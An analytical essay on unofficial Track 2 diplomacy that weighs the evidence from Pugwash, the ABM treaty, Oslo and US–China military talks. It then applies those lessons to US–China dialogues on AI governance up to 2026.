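China stopped direct talks between the US and Chinese militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. To restart them, the two governments had to agree on how senior the participants would be and what they would discuss. If the US had formally proposed terms and China had rejected them, either side might have found it harder to try again.

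Beran told NPR, in a report carried by KPBS, that she and her colleagues first floated some possible terms in Track 2 dialogues, then took the ideas back into formal channels to negotiate. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to resume the military talks. The dialogues gave the Americans a chance to learn which terms were worth proposing, though the two governments also had official ways to communicate.

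This account rests on one person's memory, though she was describing her own work. She doesn't name the dialogues or say how the Chinese participants reacted, and NPR quotes nobody from the Chinese side. It is also unclear whether the presidents accepted the same terms the Americans had suggested. When she gave the interview, she was about to lead an organisation that runs Track 2 dialogues, which gave her a reason to emphasise their usefulness.

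The talks might have resumed anyway. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China also suspended crisis communications during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 and after a collision involving an American spy plane in 2001. Contacts must have resumed between those two suspensions. Beran's story is therefore better evidence that officials found the dialogues useful than that the agreement depended on them.

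The agreement did not settle the matter permanently either. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Pentagon official said the department was repairing a "once broken" military channel with China. He was praising the current administration's work, so he may have exaggerated the earlier problems.

### How the Pentagon learned of Chinese fears in 2020

In 2020 some people in the Chinese military apparently feared that the United States would attack China before the presidential election. There is good evidence that the Pentagon knew about this fear and tried to calm it, but much less evidence that the Pentagon learned of it through unofficial dialogues.

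On August 8 the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, called his American counterpart, Mark Esper, to say that both sides should avoid conflict. An anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that Beijing then ordered its troops in the South China Sea not to fire the first shot. In October, Esper had his policy office send China a quiet message that the United States did not intend to attack, according to Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis*. On October 30 General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and repeated the message.

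Milley told the Senate in 2021 that "concerning intelligence" had prompted the call and that he made it at Esper's direction. According to a transcript published by Rev (2021), he also said that eight people sat in on it. Mediaite's *Pentagon Report Says China Feared U.S. Would Start War* reports that the Pentagon's annual report on China later confirmed Esper's instruction, and that the Chinese defence ministry had acknowledged his reassurance in October 2020. But a former official told The Washington Times (2021) that senior officials knew of no such intelligence, and the newspaper found that the war scare was limited to the Pentagon.

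The claim that the warning came through unofficial dialogues rests on one anonymous former policymaker, who worked at the Pentagon at the time and spoke to Founders Pledge. According to this person, Chinese officials were so worried that they sent signals through Track 2 and Track 1.5 meetings with American institutions, and the signals "filtered" up until the Pentagon's leaders felt they had to call. Founders Pledge pays for such meetings, so it had a reason to welcome the story.

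Milley's testimony is consistent with this account, since the intelligence he mentioned could have included reports from people who had attended a dialogue. But that intelligence could also have come entirely from other sources, and the dialogues may have repeated what the Pentagon already knew.

Esper's quiet message, which Axios calls a "backchannel" message, was official and is not evidence of Track 2. Peter Jones explains in the magazine Canadian Government Executive that in a backchannel, governments send people with instructions to talk quietly, while people in Track 2 have no instructions. Esper's message also carried the American reassurance rather than the Chinese warning.

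If the Chinese did use unofficial dialogues, they also had official channels. According to memos that Milley gave Congress, summarised in CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021), he had also spoken to Li in December 2019 and April 2020. Perhaps a Chinese official would have found it awkward to tell an American general that Beijing suspected his president of planning a war. A professor could have said this informally without the Chinese government accusing anyone.

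The warning may not have reached many people outside the Pentagon. Axios could not establish whether anyone there told President Trump or the White House about the reassurances. This mattered little for a message that the Pentagon could answer by itself, but it would matter more for a safety norm that needed approval from several departments and the president.

In both cases, a message passed between governments that already had something to tell each other. An AI safety norm that scientists invent is harder to get adopted, because no official has asked for it and somebody in government has to decide it is worth having.

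### Where ideas get lost

In Yemen and Syria, the main obstacle was that official ("track one") negotiations had stalled. "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product," one person told Paffenholz and Hashem. Similarly, a national reconciliation dialogue in Iraq that Slim worked on from 2006 ended in 2009 because the prime minister had little interest in reconciliation. Ideas about AI faced the same problem between May 2024 and 2026, when the American and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risks. Jones says that ideas do best at "ripe" moments, when officials are looking for a new approach, and that unofficial talks can sometimes help create such moments by showing that new thinking is possible. A convener who has to wait for such a moment should keep the proposal up to date, because a test for an AI model can become obsolete in a year.

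Sometimes the participants can't reach anyone able to adopt their ideas. One interviewee complained that an early Syrian initiative had chosen "low-hanging fruit in the diaspora", people who were easy to find and spoke English but had no legitimacy. Others said that women had less access than men to the informal conversations where many of the ideas were passed on.

How many officials a participant needs to reach also depends on the political system. Matthew Evangelista, whose work on Soviet and American scientists is cited by Founders Pledge, argues that Soviet centralisation sometimes helped new ideas, because a proposal the general secretary supported could succeed despite strong opposition from the military and industry. Founders Pledge thinks the same might be true of China under Xi, but calls this a major uncertainty. Centralisation also makes it easier for one person to block an idea.

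Even a well-connected participant may find that officials don't want outside advice. Jones says they fear losing control of an issue, and that unofficial talks can complicate their lives. Slim has met officials in the Middle East who regard such talks as "unnecessary background noise", although she thinks officials have become more willing to listen. Officials may also be overwhelmed. Several people working on Yemen and Syria said too many projects were bringing overlapping recommendations to the same UN envoy. One suggested that five organisations would have more influence if they made the same recommendation at the same time. This would probably work, but it would also make one shared opinion look like five independent ones.

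Participants can also have trouble persuading their own side. Kelman and others called this the problem of "re-entry". Someone who has changed her mind after days of discussion returns to colleagues who were not there and have no reason to change theirs. For example, if an American engineer comes home from Shanghai convinced that Chinese experts are serious about the risk of losing control of AI, her colleagues may just think she is naive.

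An idea can reach an official without the conditions that made it acceptable. Suppose American and Chinese delegates agree that their governments could ban AI-run cyberattacks on hospitals if both sides report incidents, outside experts check the reports, and companies may still test hospital systems for weaknesses. A professor puts all of this in a memo, which a junior official shortens. An adviser then mentions the shortened version in a meeting, and the minister hears only that the other side will accept a ban.

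Suppose a proposal with three conditions passes through four people, each with a 90 per cent chance of keeping each condition. All three conditions survive about 28 per cent of the time (0.9 to the twelfth power), compared with 53 per cent if it passes through two people. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Founders Pledge favours dialogues that bring experts close to decision-makers, since fewer people can then simplify the idea. A convener can also write the conditions into the same sentence as the proposal and ask to see the summary that goes to the minister.

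### Changes of government, and Washington in 2026

Elections can remove the officials who knew about a dialogue and wanted its advice. Founders Pledge argues that dialogues can also protect against this loss. If a new president has no interest in an issue, unofficial talks can continue and perhaps bring in people who have just lost their government jobs. Some of them may return to office four years later, so negotiations need not start over. This example is hypothetical and assumes that funders will keep paying for four years and that the old work will still be useful, even though AI changes a lot in that time.

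In September 2026, some participants told NPR that the Trump administration was less engaged with Track 2 dialogues than earlier administrations had been, and that this made the work harder. KPBS does not name them or explain how the administration was less engaged. Officials might have stopped attending, reading the readouts or asking participants to float ideas. A dialogue could cope more easily with officials who don't attend than with officials who don't read anything from it.

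Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubts that the dialogues can replace leadership, but said they could still "redirect things and buy time" and prepare for new official talks. Samm Sacks, who had joined several of the summer's AI discussions in China, thought the two governments could help most by signaling at a high level that they needed to address AI safety together. Beran said the National Committee was considering how to use whatever Trump and Xi said at their coming summit to begin discussing AI at its next meeting. Officials can therefore help a dialogue through their public statements, even if they never attend.

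These interviews took place shortly before Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the official AI dialogue with China. The administration was clearly willing to talk to Beijing, and may have preferred to do so directly. The new dialogue gives participants in informal dialogues somewhere to send their ideas, but officials there may not read them, particularly if the participants' best contacts left office with President Biden.

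### Whether to invite people close to power

A convener who wants ideas to reach decision-makers will want participants with good contacts. But Carson reports that Kelman and another scholar, Christopher Mitchell, thought people close to decision-makers were more likely to conform politically and resist change. The Asian forums faced the same autonomy dilemma. Carson also cites research by Esra Çuhadar and Bruce Dayton on Israeli–Palestinian dialogues, which found that even influential participants had to promote the results actively and that officials had to be open to outside information.

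The dilemma is less serious if one person produces an idea and another takes it to officials. Suppose closeness to government runs from 0 to 1, and a participant at closeness *c* has a probability of 1 − *c* of offering an idea new to officials and a probability of *c* of getting it heard. One participant's chance of doing both is *c*(1 − *c*), which is at most 0.25. If an independent scientist at 0.1 offers the idea and a retired official at 0.9 presents it, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the official is willing to present someone else's idea only half the time, the chance is still about 0.41.

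Real people are more complicated, but the example suggests that a mixed group may do better than a group of moderately connected people. It also shows that a lot depends on whether the retired official likes the idea enough to risk his reputation on it. He may prefer the least surprising proposal, and the scientist may be unable to tell which of her ideas he left out. A convener could reduce this problem by sending officials a short written list of every serious proposal, including those the best-connected participants disliked.

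When a government wants to test an idea or send a warning, a participant's closeness to officials is mostly an advantage, because the participant has to deliver the message accurately and be believed. Originality might even be a hindrance. Independence matters more when nobody in government knows what to do, which is often the case with AI.

### Why transfer is hard to trace

People who run dialogues often can't tell whether their ideas reached anyone. An idea may go through many versions before it becomes policy, and the people who first suggested it are usually absent when officials decide. When asked how anyone could track this transfer of ideas, one person interviewed by Paffenholz and Hashem replied, "I don't know how you would do that." Another wondered what would count as success if negotiators accepted a document from an unofficial meeting but the negotiations then stalled.

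Accounts of the same event can also differ. During the 2018 peace talks on Yemen near Stockholm, a group of Yemeni women advised the UN envoy. One attendee said parts of the roadmap drawn up at the talks came directly from the women's recommendations. Another interviewee said the women could join photo opportunities but were not in the room for the meetings. Both may be right, since a member of the group said the envoy met them each morning before the negotiations began.

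One organisation measures its influence by how often the UN envoy for Syria mentions its work to the Security Council. Mentions are easy to count but can mislead, because an official may mention a dialogue out of politeness, or use its ideas without mentioning it. In 2021 all of the envoy's briefings mentioned the Women's Advisory Board, a group of Syrian women who advise him, while critics complained that the board had little influence.

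Funders can also do harm by demanding proof that a dialogue influenced official talks. Some interviewees feared that publicising such a connection would endanger participants, though this risk is more serious in Syria than in most AI dialogues. Others said that some discussions are useful because nobody expects them to influence negotiations.

If conveners of AI dialogues kept dated records of what they sent to officials, historians could more easily compare the proposals with the policies that followed. But governments like informal dialogues partly because they can deny any connection to them, and an official who has borrowed an idea may not want a record of where it came from.

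## What earlier dialogues achieved, and how that can be shown

Governments tend to allow informal dialogues when they are already inclined to agree. Disputes that include these dialogues may therefore end in agreement more often than other disputes, even if the dialogues contribute nothing. This selection effect makes a convener's list of successes hard to interpret.

### A dialogue that does nothing

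Suppose there are 100 disputes (the numbers are invented). Fifty are ripe, meaning that both governments are looking for a way out, and 60 per cent of these settle. Only 10 per cent of the 50 unripe disputes settle. Dialogues take place in 40 of the ripe disputes and 10 of the unripe ones, and have no effect on any of them.

| | Ripe disputes | Unripe disputes | Settlement rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
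| With a dialogue | 40, of which 24 settle | 10, of which 1 settles | 25 of 50, or 50% |
| Without a dialogue | 10, of which 6 settle | 40, of which 4 settle | 10 of 50, or 20% |

A funder who saw only the last column would think that dialogues raised the chance of a settlement by 30 percentage points.

The difference disappears if we compare only ripe disputes, since 60 per cent of them settle with or without a dialogue. But researchers can't observe ripeness directly, and a rough guess doesn't fully remove the difference. Suppose a researcher correctly labels 80 per cent of the ripe disputes and 80 per cent of the unripe ones. Among those she labels ripe, about 57 per cent settle with a dialogue and 35 per cent without. Among those she labels unripe, the figures are 35 and 13 per cent. The useless dialogues still seem to add 22 points in both groups, because half of the "unripe" disputes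 with dialogues are really ripe, compared with only 2 of the 34 without.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. In *Diplomacy Becomes Them*, Christiansen (2019) observes that the most entrenched conflicts attract the most attempts to resolve them. If 40 of the dialogues took place in unripe disputes and only 10 in ripe ones, the settlement rate would be 20 per cent with a dialogue and 50 per cent without, and the same useless meetings would look harmful.

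An experiment could avoid the problem by randomly choosing which disputes got a dialogue, but no government would let researchers decide whether its citizens could talk to a rival. Most of the evidence therefore comes from single cases.

### Four tests for a single case

The first check is whether an idea appeared in the dialogue before officials adopted it, and preferably before they had thought of it at all. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013) describes a Track 2 dialogue in Tajikistan that agreed on principles for negotiation just before official talks began in 1994. That order is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the talks, but both sides may have been becoming more willing to talk, which would explain the dialogue and the negotiations equally well.

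A match between a dialogue's proposals and the text of a later agreement is better evidence, especially if the wording or details are unusual. Americans and Iranians met unofficially for more than ten years before Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement in November 2013. Allen and colleagues compared its terms with proposals that American participants had published. One proposal would have stopped Iran from producing uranium enriched to 20 per cent and capped enrichment at between 3.5 and 5 per cent. Under the agreement, Iran stopped enriching beyond 5 per cent and had to dilute or convert its 20 per cent stockpile.

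This is a close match, but ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to about that level, so the negotiators could easily have chosen the same limit on their own. The participants had also proposed measures that do not appear in the interim terms, such as allowing nuclear fuel work in Iran only under a multilateral arrangement. If a group makes enough proposals, at least one will match almost any agreement. Better evidence of influence is that Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, and the White House official Puneet Talwar had both taken part in the unofficial talks before they negotiated officially.

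Testimony is most useful when it comes from officials who gain nothing by praising a dialogue, especially those who would rather take the credit themselves.

The last test is whether there is a plausible account of what would have happened without the dialogue. It is the hardest because it requires taking the other explanations seriously, and a case that passes the first three tests can still fail it.

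### The sealed seismic stations

Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) repeats the common view that the Pugwash conferences helped lay the foundations for several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The evidence for their influence is quite different for these two treaties.

In 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The main difficulty was that an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Western governments wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government feared that the inspectors would spy.

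That September, at a Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement outlining a large system of automatic seismic stations. These sealed "black boxes" would record ground movements, and an international authority would check the records. However, the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists noted that the United States had suggested unmanned stations in earlier negotiations, as a supplement to inspections. The Pugwash scientists therefore revived and developed an earlier official idea.

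The idea spread quickly. Khrushchev (1962) mentioned it in a letter to President Kennedy on September 28, three weeks after the conference, and credited two British scientists. Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the suggestions were interesting, but that there would have to be many more stations than Khrushchev wanted and that some inspections would still be necessary. By January the American negotiator, William Foster, was reading his Soviet counterparts a list of suggestions for stations in the United States, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

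The case therefore easily passes the first three tests. The timing fits, the officials discussed the same device, and the two leaders mentioned Pugwash in their letters, and neither had any obvious reason to flatter it.

People have also claimed that the black boxes eased the deadlock over inspections, but when Khrushchev offered three stations and accepted two or three inspections a year in December, he was returning to an old position on inspections. Kennedy (1963) recalled in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the Soviet Union had indicated "some time ago" that it might allow two or three. The Americans had meanwhile lowered their demand from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten.

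The stations did not remove the need for inspections either. Kennedy complained that the three proposed sites were outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so they would help to detect a tremor but not to tell whether it was a bomb. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that the system would need a very large number of instruments, which somebody would have to service and a government might interfere with (Hansard, 1962). Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations, and the two sides held ten meetings in January. In February, a British member of parliament still described a deadlock between three inspections and seven or eight (Hansard, *Nuclear Tests*).

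The governments avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, which banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Nobody needed the black boxes any more, so they were never installed. Kennedy had already written in the autumn of 1962 that the two sides were "within striking distance" of a treaty on those three environments. The boxes gave negotiators something to discuss and may have kept them talking for a few months longer, but it is hard to argue that the treaty depended on them. Documents published by the National Security Archive suggest several other reasons for the American position, including world opinion, pressure from allies and concern about the spread of nuclear weapons.

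Pugwash may have helped the test ban in other ways. According to the EA Forum's article on Pugwash, a literature review by the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, found relatively strong evidence that the conferences played a key role in both treaties. The letters of 1962 and 1963 don't support such a strong claim for the black boxes.

The letters also document a rare example of the confusion that George Shultz later worried about. Khrushchev had correctly attributed the idea to a Pugwash conference in September. By December, judging by Kennedy's reply, he was calling it a British proposal to which the United States had agreed. Kennedy answered that he had heard of it as a *Soviet* proposal. He added that the American scientists who signed the statement had spoken as individuals, that none had discussed it with responsible officials, and that none was a seismologist. Khrushchev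 may have misunderstood, or he may have seen an advantage in treating the scientists' signatures as a commitment. Kennedy had to correct him during a negotiation, but the confusion seems to have done little damage. The two leaders' more serious misunderstanding, about how many inspections the Americans would accept, came from a conversation between officials.

### The road to the treaty of 1972

Anti-ballistic missiles are supposed to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two sites each for these missiles, and they later reduced the limit to one. This left both countries mostly undefended, so each had to accept that the other could destroy it.

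American scientists had worked out why this might be safer. If one country builds a defence, its rival can overwhelm it by building more warheads, which is cheaper, so the arms race gets worse. Defences also work better against a weak attack than a strong one. In a crisis, each side would have a reason to strike first, because its defences would then face only the warheads the other side had left.

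The claim that Pugwash helped bring about limits on anti-ballistic missiles has four steps: Americans developed the argument for limits, they persuaded influential Soviet scientists of it at Pugwash and related meetings, those scientists told Soviet leaders, and the leaders then agreed to the limits. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* examines each step, relying mostly on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. For his book *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista worked in Russian archives and interviewed Russian and Western activists and policymakers. He concluded that outsiders sometimes played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

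There is good evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after thought that informal meetings in between had persuaded him. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel names two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who heard the American case and afterwards helped persuade their government.

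In a later letter to their American colleagues, a group of Soviet scientists also credited American physicists with key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists that missile defences would be futile and counterproductive (von Hippel, 2013). But they were writing to ask whether the Americans had changed their minds, so they had a reason to remind the Americans of their earlier success. They also dated the persuasion to the late 1960s rather than 1964. It may have taken several years, or their memories may have been imprecise.

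The next step, from the scientists to the leaders, is less certain. Soviet Pugwash participants had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to others who made the decision, but Rani finds very little evidence of what the participants told them. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them, and the disagreement attracted the leaders' attention. Soviet officials attended a related meeting that December. One Soviet participant was a KGB agent, who may have reported the discussions directly to the leadership and so helped to spread the Americans' argument.

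Evangelista could not fill all of these gaps. Russian Peace and Democracy's notes on a conversation with him, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), record that he had worked in the Soviet archives but that they contained less than one might hope.

The leaders could also have agreed to the limits for other reasons. They badly wanted some kind of arms control agreement, and American officials were making the same argument to them directly. They may also have decided that missile defence would never work, in which case they lost almost nothing by giving it up. Rani considers it about equally likely that this was enough to persuade them or that some leaders were still optimistic about the technology and would not have agreed without the scientists' warnings.

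On her estimate, the probability that the scientists' advice was necessary is therefore about 0.5. The probability that Pugwash was necessary should be lower, because some Soviet citizens who never attended had reached the same opinion by reading American arguments and thinking for themselves. If there was, say, a one-in-five chance that the Soviet participants would have done the same without Pugwash, that probability falls to 0.4.

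Rani nevertheless calls the case a "big win" and says it shows that unofficial talks can have very large effects. One reader pointed out that this fits awkwardly with her own summary, which rates the evidence of influence on the government as weak. *Communicators in the Cold War*, a history of Pugwash and the US–Soviet Study Group, goes further than Rani, calling the two a "political success story" and crediting the Americans with a radical change in Moscow's position. It is probably more accurate to say that the scientists may well have tipped a decision that leaders were already inclined to make.

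Rani doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race, since neither country had near-term plans for a nationwide defence against a full attack and the Soviet stock of warheads kept growing fast. She thinks its main benefit was to improve relations and make later agreements easier.

Another reader, who was writing a doctoral thesis on arms control, worried that Rani had chosen the case because it was a success. Rani replied that she wanted to know how much the best dialogues can achieve, because a few big successes may account for most of the benefit. That is reasonable, but a funder also needs to know how many dialogues fail for each one that succeeds, which no single case can show.

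The case is more informative about how a dialogue can work. One side brought an argument and the other gradually accepted it. Americans could explain in person why limits were in the Soviet interest, whereas articles in American journals discussed what was good for the United States. The conferences alone did not provide enough time for this, so the smaller meetings that grew out of them were essential. The participants did not invent a new policy together, which is what many conveners hope for, and neither government seems to have used the meetings to reveal its plans for missile defence.

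Dialogues could also convey facts. Founders Pledge quotes Evangelista as saying that Soviet moderates relied on their foreign contacts even for basic data on the balance of American and Soviet forces, because their own government kept it so secret.

### Oslo: an agreement that did not last

The Oslo process is much easier to trace. *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton, 2012) describes how it began with unofficial, Norwegian-sponsored meetings between Israeli academics and people affiliated with the Palestine Liberation Organization. Officials then took over the same talks and produced the 1993 agreement, so the connection is clear without comparing texts.

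It is less clear what would have happened without the Norwegian talks. The two leaderships might have used another unofficial channel, such as Herbert Kelman's meetings, which dated back to the 1980s, or the series that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had sponsored. They may have needed at least one such channel without needing any particular one. If so, judging each dialogue separately and then adding up the results would be misleading, because all of them could look useless.

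The agreement did not bring peace. An Israeli extremist assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, the Camp David summit failed in 2000, and a Palestinian uprising, the second Intifada, began that autumn. Çuhadar and Dayton list many explanations for the collapse, including leaders who could not manage their own hardliners, badly prepared negotiators, faults in the American mediation and a lack of ways to enforce agreements. They mainly blame the official process.

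Some critics partly blame the methods that had made the agreement possible. They argue that Oslo relied too much on secret talks between small groups and did too little to win public support. The argument is plausible, but Çuhadar and Dayton think it needs more study because there were also many grassroots projects after 1993.

A second set of talks makes the success of the first look less repeatable. In 1995 Israeli and Palestinian teams met in Stockholm, working closely with senior officials on both sides. Allen and colleagues report that the teams reached an understanding of what a final peace agreement would involve. The teams had official connections and a draft, which most conveners want, but no formal negotiations followed.

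The Oslo talks also show why a convener should decide in advance what would count as success. An evaluator would have called them a success in 1993 but might have called them a failure in 2001. For an AI safety norm, adoption, compliance and fewer accidents are different results. The Seoul commitments, for example, did much better on adoption than on compliance.

### Studies of many cases

Statistical studies can include the failures that histories of famous cases leave out. Böhmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, describes his work as the first large quantitative comparison of mediation by official actors, by unofficial ones and by both together. He found official mediation tended to be the most effective single type, because governments have more resources and leverage over the parties. Combined efforts could do better than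 either type alone.

Böhmelt tried to correct for selection with a Heckman model. One part of the model estimates which conflicts get a mediator. The other estimates how well mediation works, allowing for unobserved features of a conflict that may affect both whether it gets a mediator and how it ends. This is a serious attempt to solve the problem in the invented example, but the result depends on assumptions about those unobserved features.

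The correction also accounts for whether a conflict gets mediation, but not for who mediates it. If private organisations prefer to join official mediators whose talks are already going well, combined efforts would succeed more often even if the private organisations added nothing. A mediator tries to settle a particular conflict, while most AI dialogues have no settlement to reach and a convener with no leverage over anyone. The result gives some support to the idea that unofficial talks work best alongside official ones, but it is only indirect evidence about AI.

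Çuhadar and Dayton tried to list every unofficial project between Israelis and Palestinians from 1992 to 2004. They found 79, asked pioneers in the field to check the list, and recorded whether each project aimed to produce an outcome, such as proposals for negotiators, or to improve relationships. They also interviewed 19 practitioners in depth and held two workshops.

| Period | Aimed at an outcome | Aimed at relationships | Both | Total |
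| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the Oslo agreement | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| From Oslo to the second Intifada | 28 | 14 | 2 | 44 |
| After the Intifada began | 9 | 14 | 2 | 25 |

The totals exaggerate the later decline, because the middle period lasted about seven years and the last one only about four. Projects aimed at an outcome fell from about four a year to a little over two, while those aimed at relationships rose from two to about three and a half. This pattern is consistent with selection. People organised more meetings to draft proposals while officials were negotiating and might use them, and turned to other work when the negotiations collapsed. Years with many outcome-focused projects would therefore have more official agreements than years with few, whatever the projects achieved.

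The inventory counts projects but does not measure their effects. The interviews show that the organisers knew little about those effects. Practitioners had many beliefs about when ideas reach officials, but nobody had validated these beliefs, and few planned carefully how to pass on their results.

Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) reviewed qualitative and quantitative studies for the US Institute of Peace in *Track 2 Dialogues*, and used them to recommend different kinds of dialogue for different stages of a conflict. They call some of the evidence "dubious" and parts of their model tentative. They also warn that organisers who are unclear about what kind of dialogue they want can make a conflict worse.

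Their review interprets studies, so it doesn't produce an average effect that a funder could apply to the next dialogue. It also covers only dialogue between groups in escalated, long-running conflicts over identity, where people may need to stop seeing each other as less than human. American and Chinese AI researchers don't usually see each other that way. Many of the studies measure changes in the participants, which are much easier to observe than changes in policy. Christiansen describes a 2008 Pugwash meeting in London at which an Israeli ambassador asked for the water at dinner. An Iranian diplomat asked whether he was sure, because it was "heavy water", a substance that Iran was producing to international alarm, and everyone laughed. A survey might well have found that the guests liked each other better afterwards, but it wouldn't have measured any change in Iran's nuclear programme.

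### How far the nuclear comparison applies to AI

Some lessons from Pugwash probably apply to AI. The Soviet scientists had access to leaders, they met the Americans repeatedly, and the leaders were already interested in an agreement. Appealing to the other side's interests should also work as well now as it did then. An American who wants Chinese developers to test whether a model can copy itself would do better to explain what the Chinese government might lose from such a model than to describe American fears.

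But contact was much scarcer in the Cold War. When Pugwash began in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy. American and Chinese AI researchers can read each other's papers and meet at conferences, and there are at least a dozen Track 2 dialogues. Ending one of these dialogues would probably matter less than ending Pugwash would have in 1964, though few of these contacts give participants time to argue about policy.

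The concession may also be larger for AI. If Soviet leaders had already given up on missile defence, the 1972 treaty required them to stop building something they thought would not work. Governments and companies expect the most capable AI to be extremely useful, so they would give up far more by accepting a general limit on developing it. A ban on something neither side much wants, such as a model that evades its own developer's control, is closer to the 1972 case.

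Another difference is that private companies build most of the leading AI models, whereas in 1972 two governments controlled all of the missile defences that the treaty limited. On the Soviet side, a small group around Brezhnev could make the decision. Participants in an AI dialogue who persuade a head of state may still have to persuade chief executives, or need a law that binds them.

AI is changing quickly, which makes a long campaign of persuasion riskier. The treaty came eight years after American scientists made their case to Soviet colleagues in 1964, and the technology was still recognisably the same. Eight years before 2026, OpenAI had released only its first GPT model. A dialogue that took as long today might produce an agreement about systems no longer in use. Norms about results, such as a ban on helping people build biological weapons, should last longer than norms that specify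 a particular test or amount of computing power.

Verification is probably the greatest difficulty. Outsiders can detect even an underground nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a company has run a safety test on a model.

Scientists at Venice in 2024 proposed tamper-resistant records and monitoring devices in AI chips. Like the black boxes, these are meant to let a rival check compliance without sending people who might spy. Macmillan's objections apply to the new devices too. Governments would need a great many of them, somebody would have to maintain them, and the country where they were installed might find a way to fool them. Governments would still have to investigate unexplained readings, and might want to send inspectors. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many such visits to allow.

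## US–China talks on AI from 2019 to 2026

American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI privately for about five years when their presidents endorsed official talks on AI in 2023. The two governments met once, in 2024, then let the talks lapse until 2026. The informal talks can therefore be compared with the official ones at each stage, though most information about the informal talks comes from participants.

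### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held the first round of their dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. The American participants include Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who both used to work in government. Edelman's Chinese counterpart is Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS. Brookings reports that the two appeared on stage together at a UN conference in Geneva in mid-2026.

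The dialogue had been much quieter before that. A few weeks before the official talks of May 2024, the organisers wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that they had been discreet partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, paid for the meetings. The organisers say the meetings took place in neutral countries, although the ninth round was in Munich and Germany is an American ally.

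The teams wanted to find out how each government decides to use AI in national security, and whether both could accept the same limits. By early 2024 they had agreed on three limits. Militaries should follow international law when they use weapons with AI, including the rules that they may attack only military targets and must not cause excessive harm to civilians. They should keep such weapons under "appropriate human oversight or control". Humans, not AI, should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

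Hardly any government would openly call for illegal weapons, and "appropriate" is vague. The nuclear limit is more specific because it applies to a particular decision and restricts who can make it.

The teams met in Munich on February 18, 2024, and discussed the first six terms for their glossaries: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. They compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published and did not try to write a shared definition of each term.

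A compromise definition written by professors would have been less useful, because neither army would have been using it. But anyone could have looked up the official definitions, so discussing them in person was worthwhile only if the participants could explain why the agencies had chosen them.

### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but produced no joint statement or plan to work together. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, describes the two delegations as having different purposes.

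| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who led | The National Security Council and the State Department | The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Who else took part | Senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies | The science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator |
| Apparent purpose | To manage particular risks from AI | To steady relations with Washington |
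| Main complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI industry, including its access to chips |
| View of global governance | A loose "global consensus" | Rules based on broad agreement, with the UN at the centre |
| Own description of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" |

Hass blames mismatched expectations and calls the meeting "diplomatically unprepared". *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) contrasts the American technical experts with Chinese diplomats who hoped to loosen export controls. The contrast may have been less stark, since several Chinese agencies with technical duties also took part. But the diplomats who led the delegation did not usually handle technical negotiations on AI, and the specialists may have had little influence over the agenda.

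Geopolitechs judges the meeting more favorably, as preparation for later talks, and considers it progress that the two governments could discuss AI safety calmly during a dispute over chips. This is fair for a first meeting, but no further talks took place for two years.

Better informal preparation might have helped. Track 2 participants could have asked their counterparts who was likely to lead the Chinese delegation and what it would want. If they learned that diplomats would lead it and wanted to talk about chips, the Americans could have sent someone authorised to listen to the complaint, or suggested a separate meeting on chips. Experts from both countries could also have suggested one small task to the officials, such as comparing how each country tests models for dangerous abilities.

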